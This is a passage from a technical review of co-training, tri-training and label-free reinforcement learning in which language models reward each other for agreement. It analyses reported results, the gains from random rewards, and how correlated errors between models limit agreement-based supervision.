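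Tri-training also beat self-training, by 1.7 points on reviews and by about half a point in a tagging test with a tenth of the labels. Søgaard had found almost no difference between the two methods, but used decision trees that became nearly identical and tested them only on newspaper text. Ruder and Plank's networks were larger, trained separately, and applied to text where they had more room to improve.

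In their analysis of the tagging errors, some words in the new text had a tag that they never had in the training data, as when "message" is a noun in every newspaper sentence but a verb in an email. Tri-training slightly lowered accuracy on such words in all five kinds of text, for example from 11.1 to 10.0 percent in emails. All three networks had learned from the same newspaper sentences, so they probably agreed on the familiar tag and passed it on as a pseudo-label. For words that never appeared in the training data, tri-training improved accuracy in three of the five kinds of text.

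The variant that uses only examples on which the third classifier disagrees had mixed results. With a tenth of the tagging labels, it scored highest, at 89.70 percent against 89.56 for ordinary tri-training, and used about a third as many pseudo-labels. On reviews it reached only 77.58 percent. If the classifiers' errors were independent, about 11 percent of the pseudo-labels on these examples would be wrong for the taggers and about 24 percent for the review classifiers. The variant therefore suits learners that are already fairly accurate.

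### Starting accuracy

A weak learner can gain a lot from a strong one without doing it much harm. Clark and colleagues started one of two taggers, C&C and TnT, with 500 hand-tagged sentences and the other with 50. When C&C started with 50, its accuracy rose from 73.2 to 91.3 percent, while TnT's rose from 91.0 to 91.3. When TnT started with 50, its accuracy rose from 81.3 to 90.0 percent and overtook that of C&C, which rose from 88.3 to 89.4. When both taggers started with 50, they stopped at about 85 percent, so the result depended mostly on how good the better tagger was at the start.

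Co-training and tri-training did not improve taggers that were already accurate on newspaper text. After training on most of the hand-tagged newspaper corpus, C&C scored 96.78 percent before naive co-training and 96.76 after it, and TnT stayed at 96.46. Ruder and Plank reported gains with a similarly large labeled set, but on web text, where the unlabeled text contained things the tagger had not learned from the labeled text. On newspaper text, their tagger went from 97.50 to 97.45 percent with tri-training.

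### Class balance

Blum and Mitchell found that their results were sensitive to the ratio of positive to negative pages that each classifier added. They could match the true ratio because people had already labeled every page. Matsubara, Monard and Prati (2006) point out that nobody can estimate the class distribution in advance from only a few labels. If 22 percent of pages are positive, a random sample of 12 will contain at most one positive page or at least five about a third of the time. The estimated share would then be below 9 percent or above 41 percent.

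A wrong ratio of positives to negatives forces even good classifiers to assign wrong labels. Over 30 rounds, about 310 pages entered Blum and Mitchell's pool, and about 68 would have been positive. If each classifier had added two positives and two negatives per round, and they had never picked the same page, they would have labeled 120 pages positive. At least 50 of those labels would have been wrong. Clark and colleagues avoided the problem by passing on whole sentences, which contain nouns, verbs and other words in roughly their natural proportions.

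### Noise over many rounds

Accuracy in the tagging experiments never fell, however many rounds of co-training were run. Pierce and Cardie (2001) had found the opposite in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, where the task was to mark where noun phrases begin and end. The quality of the pseudo-labels declined as co-training continued, which limited what further rounds could achieve.

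The studies differ in method as well as task. Pierce and Cardie gave their classifiers separate views of the same text, while Clark and colleagues gave two different programs the same view. Co-training had also usually selected examples by the classifier's confidence, which lets mistakes the classifier is confident about into the training data early. TnT gives no confidence scores for whole sentences, so the tagging experiments could not select examples this way. Clark and colleagues left open whether the task or the method had protected their experiments.

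The taggers' high agreement may be part of the explanation. At 97 percent agreement, co-training is close to self-training, and new sentences neither help nor hurt much. Accuracy then levels off, and the taggers' shared errors remain. Clark and colleagues still warn that naive co-training adds new labels in every round, whether or not they help, and that noise could eventually lower accuracy. They recommend choosing the number of sentences per round by testing on correctly labeled text that the taggers have not trained on.

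## Language models that reward each other for agreement

Classical co-training uses seed labels to find a first predictor that does better than chance. A pretrained language model can often do better than chance with just a prompt describing the task. Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, used unlabeled data to co-train a large prompted model with a smaller model built for a single task. With GPT-3, they could see only the output probabilities, so they trained a small calibration model to adjust those probabilities. With T0, an open model that would have taken too much computing power to retrain in full, they trained a set of numerical vectors that act as part of the prompt. The method significantly improved results on difficult datasets where prompting had been much less accurate than training on full labels.

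In *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification*, Rahman and Caragea (2025) kept the large model fixed. Phi-3, a model with 14 billion parameters, labeled every unlabeled text once, and two much smaller classifiers trained on these pseudo-labels. The classifiers exchanged weights for the texts rather than labels. Over repeated passes through the data, each classifier recorded the probability it gave to Phi-3's label for a text. The mean c and standard deviation v of these probabilities set the text's weight in the other classifier's training. One classifier passed on c + v and the other c − v. A text with c = 0.9 and v = 0.05 therefore had about the same weight for both, while a text with c = 0.5 and v = 0.4 had a weight of 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. The two formulas were meant to keep the classifiers from becoming alike.

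Over five text datasets, the pair of classifiers had an average error rate of 23.3 percent, against 25.0 percent for Phi-3. Little of this improvement came from exchanging weights. On the three datasets that Rahman and Caragea examined more closely, two classifiers that gave all labels equal weight had an error rate of 37.2 percent. A single classifier that weighted the labels had an error rate of 33.9 percent, and the pair that exchanged weights had one of 33.0 percent. Averaging two classifiers' predictions may account for part of that 0.9-point difference. Ordinary co-training without Phi-3's labels did worst, at 40.8 percent. The method needed 20 to 2,000 seed labels per dataset, both to set the first weights and for a final round of training.

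### How Co-RL works

Yang and colleagues published Co-RL, with its peer-agreement reward, in August 2026. When two models train each other, every batch of questions goes through four steps:

1. Each model samples 12 rollouts per question, and a program extracts the final answers.
2. Each model's most frequent answer becomes the target for the other model. If there is a tie, the answer that came up first wins.
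3. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the other model's target and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO compares the rewards within each model's own group of 12 and updates each model separately.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. Model A answers 12 in five rollouts and 15 in seven, while model B answers 12 in ten rollouts and 15 in two. A's target is B's majority answer, 12, so A's five correct rollouts get an advantage of 1.18 each and its seven wrong ones get −0.85 each. But B's target is A's majority answer, 15, so B's two wrong rollouts get an advantage of 2.24 each and its ten correct ones get −0.45 each.

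The exchange therefore trains A toward the correct answer, 12, and B toward the wrong one, 15. If each model had trained on its own majority, A would have moved toward 15 and B toward 12. Whenever the two majorities differ, at least one model receives a wrong target. A wrong target has no effect on a model that never gives that answer, which limits the damage. If none of B's rollouts had ended in 15, all its rewards would have been 0 and GRPO would have skipped the question.

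When they use three models, Yang and colleagues arrange them in a ring, where A supplies targets for B, B for C, and C for A. Unlike in tri-training, no two models have to agree on a target. In the earlier example, where each model erred independently on 20 percent of the examples, 5.9 percent of the labels tri-training's rule assigned were wrong, and 32 percent of the examples got no label. In a ring of such models, every question would get a target, but 20 percent of the targets would be wrong.

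The table compares the classical methods with Co-RL.

| | Co-training | Tri-training | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed labels | 12 in the web-page experiment | A small labeled set | None |
| First predictor | Classifiers trained on the seed labels | Classifiers trained on samples of the seed labels | Pretrained language models |
| Views | Page text and link text | One, shared by all | One, shared by all (an extended version rewords the questions for one model) |
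| Who labels | Both classifiers, for a shared set | The other two classifiers, if they agree | One other model, by majority vote |
| Selection of sure examples | The most confident few in each round | Examples on which two classifiers agree | None |
| Error check | None, but the seed labels stay in the training set | Estimated error on the seed labels | None |
| Update | Retrain on all labels so far | Retrain on seed labels and accepted pseudo-labels | One GRPO update per batch |

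Co-RL has neither seed labels nor an error check. In tri-training, the seed labels train the first classifiers, stay in the training set in every round, and provide an estimate of how many pseudo-labels are wrong. In Co-RL, pretraining replaces the seed labels only in producing the initial models. It does that well, since the two smallest models in the main experiments could already solve 44 and 56 percent of the MATH-500 problems, whose answers are almost impossible to guess. But once training has begun, Co-RL cannot detect a wrong answer that both models give.

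Co-RL also gives every question a target, whether the winning answer got all 12 votes or only three. This resembles Wang and Zhou's version of co-training, where each classifier labels randomly chosen examples for the other. GRPO skips questions on which a model's rollouts all match the target or all miss it, but that depends on the model being trained, not on the other model's confidence. Each target is used for a single update, as in test-time reinforcement learning.

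Models can also share what they learn while a program checks their answers. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained models from different families together this way. They compared three kinds of exchange and favored one in which a model receives another's solution only if its own attempts failed and the program has confirmed that the other model succeeded. Co-training was designed to find such examples, where one model succeeds and another fails, but this method needs known correct answers or some other reliable test to identify them.

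### Results on seven benchmarks

Yang and colleagues trained two pairs of models on the questions from the three hardest of the five levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, without using the answers. The smaller pair was Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the larger pair was Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and Meta develops the Llama models. The number before "B" is the model's parameter count in billions.

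In the extended version, Co-RL+, one model in each pair receives questions reworded by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. For example, a problem about the shortest angle bisector of a triangle becomes one about the shortest path across a triangular park, with the same answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three mathematics tests, three programming tests and GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions.

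| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | True answers | Co-RL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 47.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 47.7 |

Co-RL+ raised the averages by 3.0 to 7.9 points. It beat the majority-vote reward by 0.8 to 3.4 points and did slightly better than rewards based on the true answers. Another model's votes can't be more accurate than the true answers, so the lead over true-answer rewards must have some other cause, such as the reworded questions or chance differences between training runs.

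For Qwen2.5-7B, Co-RL+'s lead over training on true answers comes entirely from GPQA, where it scored 31.3 percent against 24.2. That difference is 14 of 198 questions, and guessing would score about 25 percent because each question has four options. Training on true answers scored higher on all three mathematics tests, and across the six tests other than GPQA it averaged 63.5 percent, compared with 62.8 for Co-RL+. For the other three models, Co-RL+ leads even without GPQA.

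A weaker model can help a stronger one. When Qwen2.5-7B trained with Qwen2.5-3B, the larger model reached 57.4 percent and the smaller 47.8 percent. When the smaller model was used only as a teacher, the larger one reached 55.8 percent, slightly above the 54.9 percent it reached with its own votes. Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.2 percent when it trained with Llama-3.1-8B without reworded questions, so rewording added almost nothing for this model.

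The results with three models were less clear. Llama-3.2-3B scored higher in the ring than in the pair (44.7 percent against 43.9), but Qwen2.5-3B scored lower (48.5 percent against 49.3). The figures for the pair also include rewording. Three models were tried as the third member of the ring. Phi-4-mini and Granite-3.3-2B gained 1.2 and 1.5 points more there than with their own majority votes, while Qwen3-1.7B gained the same amount either way.

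In tests with models that also read images, Co-RL beat majority voting in six of eight cases and was less than 0.2 points behind in the other two. Its largest lead, 6.5 points, came in a case where majority voting had made the model worse than before training.

Co-RL trains two models, so it needs about twice as much computation as training one model on its own votes. To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues trained each model in a pair separately on its own majority votes. Each model answered the test questions by a vote of eight rollouts. When the two models voted together, each contributed four. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the three mathematics tests.

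| Model | Own majority vote | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| Both voting together | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| Both voting together | 69.7 | 72.3 |

Co-RL was ahead in every row, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage. But the advantage was only 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, and the ten-point advantage for Llama-3.2-3B is doubtful. Llama-3.2-3B trained on its own votes scored 65.7 percent on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic, with eight votes per question, but 77.9 percent with single answers in the main results. Voting usually raises accuracy, so something probably went wrong in the equal-compute run or its grading. On the other two tests, Co-RL's lead for this model averaged 4.4 points.

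### Gains from random rewards

A model can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes a case in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 21.4 points, while rewards based on the correct answers raised it by 29.1. The Llama and OLMo-2 model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Since random rewards can produce most of the gain in some Qwen models, a model that improves when rewarded for agreement may not be improving because of the agreement.

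One explanation is that the models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced Qwen's gains under random rewards to memorized problems from MATH-500, and found that only correct rewards helped consistently on a newly made benchmark. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewards based on incorrect answers substantially improved Qwen3-8B across six benchmarks, while the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low.

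Other explanations concern the training itself. Clipping in GRPO may favor behavior to which the model already assigns high probability. An accurate model also produces fewer wrong rollouts that could be rewarded by chance. The evidence is inconsistent; for example, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its original training. They trained two of these versions on the same rollouts with the same random rewards. The version saved at the end of general pretraining gained 2.9 points on average, while the version saved shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more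 task-focused data, gained 13.7.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability that a model already has but doesn't fully use.

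Both of Co-RL's main pairs include a Qwen model, and Yang and colleagues report no run with random rewards. They did test RENT, which rewards a model for being confident about each token, whatever answer it reaches. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 6.3 points, compared with 7.9 for Co-RL+, and Qwen2.5-3B's by 2.8. It barely changed the average of either Llama model. A confidence reward is not a random one, but these results also suggest that Qwen models improve under many kinds of reward.

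The Llama results are therefore better evidence for rewarding agreement. Co-RL+ raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B by 5.2 points and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 3.0. On MATH-500, the smaller model rose from 43.8 to 55.2 percent and the larger from 49.6 to 55.6, slightly higher than with true answers. However, much of the gain in the averages did not require a second model. Training on their own majority votes raised the models' averages by 4.4 and 1.4 points, so the second model added 0.8 and 1.6.

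The Llama results also call for caution, for two reasons. First, Mao and colleagues found the same pattern with random tokens in Llama-3.1-8B as in OLMo-2, so the effect may occur in Llama models too. Second, the Llama models took their targets from Qwen models, which were better at mathematics from the start. If Qwen had memorized answers to the MATH training questions as well, its votes would have given Llama some of the true answers. Training Llama with coin tosses in place of Qwen's votes would show how much of the gain depends on the rewards, and using newly written training questions would rule out memorized answers.

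### A second opinion from the same model

Co-RL requires training two models at once. *Co-rewarding*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses a single model and gets the second set of answers in one of two ways. One way is to have the model answer both the original question and a reworded version, then use the majority answer to each as the target for the other. The two versions are similar to two views, except that the same model processes both.

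Alternatively, a slowly changing copy of the model can act as the teacher. After each update, the copy's parameters become a weighted average,

new copy = α × old copy + (1 − α) × current model,

where α moves closer to 1 as training goes on. If α is 0.99, about 63 percent of a lasting change in the model has reached the copy after 100 updates. A mistake the model has just picked up therefore doesn't immediately become its next target. The method uses GRPO's reference copy for this purpose. A third version combines the slow copy with rewording.

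The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH.

| Source of reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Own majority vote | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Reworded questions | 81.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow copy | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 81.4 | 91.0 | 54.1 | 13.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

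All three versions beat the majority vote on three of the tests but did worse than it on AIME, the hardest. The large gain on GSM8K probably reflects little improvement in reasoning. The model may mainly have learned to present its answers in the expected form, since a model that solves 72 percent of competition problems should be able to solve more than 28 percent of grade-school ones.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat other methods that reward a model from its own outputs by an average of 3.3 points across several mathematics benchmarks and models, and by 7.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But when Yang and colleagues tested the slow-copy version on seven benchmarks, it scored lower than a plain majority vote for both 3B models and only slightly higher for the two larger ones.

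### Rewards without a final answer

Majority votes need short answers that a program can compare, but two good essays or pieces of advice will rarely match. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) instead rewards a response for being likely according to a second model. The second model reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The negative logarithm of this probability measures how surprising the token is, and less surprising tokens earn higher rewards. In the paper's illustration, a thoughtful answer has an average surprise of 0.6 and an empty one has 3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55 and 3 percent.

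The second model stays fixed, so only the first one learns. Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a larger model from Google's Gemma family to score the responses. Two other language models then compared the trained models' responses to 805 prompts with those of the original models. They preferred the trained models in 52.5 to 71.4 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no change.

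Gorbett and Shirazi also ran a kind of control that Co-RL lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with several second models as scorers, including one with random parameters. The trained Qwen model won 55.8 percent of comparisons when the scorer was random, 63.0 percent when it was a copy of the original model, and 70.0 percent when it was the best Gemma model. A trained scorer therefore provides useful information, and a stronger model from another family provides more than a copy does. But some of the gain appears even with a random scorer, and they ran the control only on a Qwen model.

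A high reward in this method means that the second model might have written the response itself. This is useful when the second model is better at the task, but a correct response in an unusual style can get a lower reward than a mistake the second model is likely to make. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that long training could push a model toward imitating the second model's style. They didn't observe this, but they didn't test long training.

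### Fine-tuning on a panel's consensus

The methods described so far take each target from one model. In a small experiment, *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used the consensus of three, which is closer to tri-training. The panel was Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B. The student, a Qwen2.5 model, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K questions. A program kept up to two solutions per question whose answers matched the panel's consensus, and the student then trained to reproduce them. This is ordinary supervised training, so the student is not trained to avoid solutions that don't match.

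Liu compared the panel's consensus with two other targets, the student's own majority answer and the true answer. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Student | Target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Panel consensus | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B | Own majority | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
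| 7B | Panel consensus | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B | True answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, training the 1.5B student on the panel's consensus achieved most of the gain from training on true answers, while training on the student's own majority answers achieved much less. Liu writes that at 7B the consensus matched or beat the student's own majority on every benchmark, but in the reported figures the student's own majority is slightly ahead on MATH-500 and GPQA. Liu suggests that a stronger student's own answers are already reliable enough to train on. A 7B student that had already been instruction-tuned did not improve with any of the targets, including the true answers.

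Each figure comes from a single training run. Liu treats differences of less than a point as noise, but the noise may be larger. On GSM8K, the 7B student gained four points more from the panel's consensus than from the true answers to the same questions. The consensus may have selected clearer solutions, since three models are more likely to agree on easy questions. But if the difference is due to chance, the three-point lead of the consensus over the 1.5B student's own majority on MATH-500 could be too.

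## How dependent language models' errors are, and which dependence does harm

Two language models can both get a question wrong without giving the same answer, since there are usually many ways to be wrong. A peer-agreement reward goes to a wrong rollout only when both models give the same wrong answer. These rewards do more harm when the wrong answers to different questions have something in common, because their effects on the model's parameters then add up instead of largely cancelling. Most of the classical theorems did not need these distinctions because they concern two classes, where two classifiers that are both wrong always give the same answer.

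### Failing on the same problems

Yang and colleagues measured how much models' failures overlap before any reinforcement learning. Seven models each gave a single answer to 500 MATH problems from the three hardest levels. The main measure was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of problems on which two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means that the models succeed and fail together no more often than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means that they always do. The table averages the results for twelve pairs.

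| Pair | Number of pairs | κ | Exactly one right | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled twice | 4 | 0.54 | 22.4% | 4.4% |
| Two models from one family | 3 | 0.51 | 24.3% | 4.0% |
| Models from different families | 5 | 0.38 | 30.8% | 3.1% |

Asking a second model from the same family was little better than asking the same model again, but asking one from a different family made a clear difference. All five cross-family pairs had a κ of at most 0.42, while all other pairs had a κ of at least 0.51.

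These figures probably understate how much the errors in Co-RL's targets overlap, because Co-RL takes its targets from votes of 12 rollouts, which depend less on luck than single answers do. A single answer depends enough on luck that κ is well below 1 even when a model is compared with itself (0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B). If we use the repeated samples to estimate and remove the variation due to luck, the correlation between two models' chances of solving a problem is roughly 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and above 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B. Problems that are hard for one model are therefore mostly hard for the other, even across families.

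Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which Yang and colleagues later trained together, were both right on 42.0 percent of the problems and both wrong on 28.6 percent. Exactly one was right on the remaining 29.4 percent, so their average error rate was 43.3 percent. If both had exactly this rate and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 19 percent of problems. (The reported κ implies unequal error rates of about 34 and 52 percent, which would lower this to 18.) They were both wrong about one and a half times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

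We can also compare the pair with Wang and Zhou's condition for two learners to improve each other. The models gave different answers to 56 percent of the problems. The condition requires more than 65 percent with equal error rates of 43.3 percent, and about 69 percent with the unequal rates, so the pair doesn't meet it in either case. Yang and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is only a rough guide because the theorem covers two classes and mathematics problems have many possible answers. The classical experiments also showed that learners can improve without meeting the condition.

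With open answers, the disagreement rate overstates how useful the pair is. The models disagreed on 56 percent of problems, but in nearly half of these cases they gave two different wrong answers. One model could correct the other only on the 29.4 percent of problems where exactly one was right.

Abney's weaker condition, in its form for open answers, does hold. The share of problems that both models got wrong, plus the share on which they gave the same wrong answer, is 30.4 percent, below the models' error rates of 34 and 52 percent. But the resulting limit of 56 percent is not very informative, because it is above both error rates.

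### Disagreement and gains in training

If disagreement gives models something to learn from, pairs that disagree more should gain more. Yang and colleagues trained each of their four main models with a peer from the same family, with a peer from another family, and with a peer from another family and reworded questions. At the end of training, the two models' majority votes agreed on an average of 79.8, 68.4 and 60.4 percent of questions, respectively. Across the twelve runs, lower agreement went with a larger gain over training on the model's own votes (r = 0.88). The correlation compares each model only with itself, so differences in ability between the four models don't affect it.

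This is strong evidence that the three versions differ in how well they work, but weaker evidence that disagreement is the reason. There are only three data points for each model, and the versions differ in other ways. A Llama model's peer from another family is a Qwen model that is better at mathematics. The rewording changes what the models read as well as how often they agree. Agreement was also measured at the end of training, when it is partly a result of how the training went. A better test would give the same model several equally accurate peers that differ only in how much their errors overlap with its own.

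### Giving the same wrong answer

Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly and make independent errors. They are both right on 36 percent of questions and both wrong on 16 percent. On yes-or-no questions, the models agree whenever both are wrong, so their shared answer is right in 36 of 52 cases, or 69 percent. If the questions are open-ended and two wrong answers match only one time in ten, the models agree on a wrong answer to 1.6 percent of questions, and their shared answer is right 96 percent of the time.

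The results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are almost the same, although their errors are far from independent. The two models gave the same wrong answer to only 9 of the 500 problems, or 1.8 percent. When they agreed, they were right 96 percent of the time. If each problem had only one possible wrong answer, they would have been right in 59 percent of the cases where they agreed. Some wrong responses may have lacked an answer that the grading program could read, which would make shared wrong answers look rarer than they are.

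The same figures show how noisy the rewards would be if each model's single answer served as the other's target. Let a be the share of a model's correct answers that get no reward, and b the share of its wrong answers that get one. Learning works when a + b is below 1, both in Blum and Mitchell's result on random label noise and in Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO. The table uses the error rates that κ implies.

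| Model being trained | a | b with open answers | b with one possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 5% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 3% | 55% |

With open answers, the two rates sum to 0.41 for Qwen and 0.16 for Llama, both well below 1. With only one possible wrong answer, the sum for Qwen would be 1.19, and its weaker peer would do more harm than good. The models' tendency to fail on the same problems is identical in both cases. What changes is how often failing together means giving the same answer. (These rates are averages, and the errors behind them are not random, so the threshold is only a guide here.)

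Multiple-choice questions fall in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

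Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company. On HELM, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions both miss. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is 74 percent. Part of this increase may come from questions whose official answer is wrong or ambiguous, since these make up a larger share of an accurate model's recorded errors.

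They also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models, which is essentially what a peer-agreement reward does. Each grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers they shared with it as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

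Kim and colleagues describe concurrent work by Goel et al. (2025), who devised a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel et al. also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models' errors may therefore overlap more as the models improve, which matters for any method that relies on those errors being different. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that Goel et al. also found that similarity makes a weaker model less useful for supervising a stronger one.

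### Error rates can matter more than correlation

Gorbett and colleagues studied the least favorable case, in which models can only accept or reject a claim. If two models wrongly accept shares p1 and p2 of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then both accept a false claim with probability

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap.

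They tested 15 models from five families on five datasets, mostly using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, it was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so using different families made little difference compared with choosing a good pair.

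This follows from the formula. If both models wrongly accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent. A more diverse peer is therefore a poor choice if it is also noticeably less accurate.

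Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without correct labels. They asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, because the claims can't both be true. Up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11 percent were. The check can't detect errors where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these are more dangerous for training.

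### When a whole panel gives the same wrong answer

The fine-tuning experiment described earlier was a small part of *LLMs as a Jury*. Liu mainly studied how far to trust an answer that several models reach independently. The panel was Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which answered without discussing the questions or seeing other solutions.

Liu derives a formula for the panel's behavior from three quantities: the models' average accuracy a, the average correlation ρ between their errors, and the probability s that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. Each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a distribution whose spread depends on ρ. Given the difficulty, the models succeed or fail independently. The probability that all M models give the same wrong answer is then

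sᴹ × the product, for j = 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The product is the probability that all the models are wrong, and sᴹ is the probability that they then all choose the popular wrong answer. Liu calls the result the shared-error floor, because no method based on agreement can detect these errors.

Correlated failures are dangerous when wrong answers also concentrate. If four models with 70 percent accuracy made independent errors, all four would be wrong on 0.8 percent of questions. With ρ = 0.5, k is 1 and the product is 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.767 × 0.825, so they are all wrong on 12.3 percent. They all give the same wrong answer on only 0.8 percent of questions if s is 0.5, but on 8.1 percent if s is 0.9.

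The table compares the formula with what the panel did. All figures except the number of questions are percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Unanimous and wrong | Predicted | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0 | 1.1 and 1.6 | 100 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 99.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 98.5 |
| GPQA | 198 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 76.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 92.5 |
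| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 70.2 |

AIME is the most encouraging case. The panel's most common answer was wrong on 57 percent of the 2025 problems, but the models never all agreed on a wrong answer in either year's set. With only 60 problems in total, the true rate of unanimous errors could be as high as 5 percent. Liu contrasts mathematics with science, but OlympiadBench is also mathematics and has a higher floor than GPQA.

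MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, has ten options per question, so models can easily pick the same wrong answer. The simple formula predicted a floor of 41 percent for it. Liu got the prediction of 15.5 percent by replacing s with the measured shares of several common wrong answers. The measured 14.3 percent may be too high, because the grading may have rejected some correct answers. The panel's accuracy was only 46 percent, which is surprisingly low for such strong models.

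Liu found this problem when inspecting the six GPQA questions on which the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected form. In a third, all four models reported an energy per mole, while the official answer gave the same quantity per gram. In a fourth, all four counted 2,500 revolutions of a particle in an accelerator instead of 3,536, apparently because they shared an assumption about how to set up the problem. Models that had learned different conventions might have disagreed on the last two questions.

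The formula has limits as a forecast. Its inputs require correct labels, and for the table, Liu measured them on the same questions whose results the formula predicts. Pairwise correlations also can't determine how often three or more models all fail, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out, so for more than two models Liu's formula has to assume a particular distribution of difficulty. On MATH-500, all the models in that study failed on the same 5.2 percent of problems, about 2.5 times the share that a similar one-factor model predicted. On GPQA, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models, but with four options and so many models, guessing alone would nearly ensure that.

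### Choosing answers by agreement

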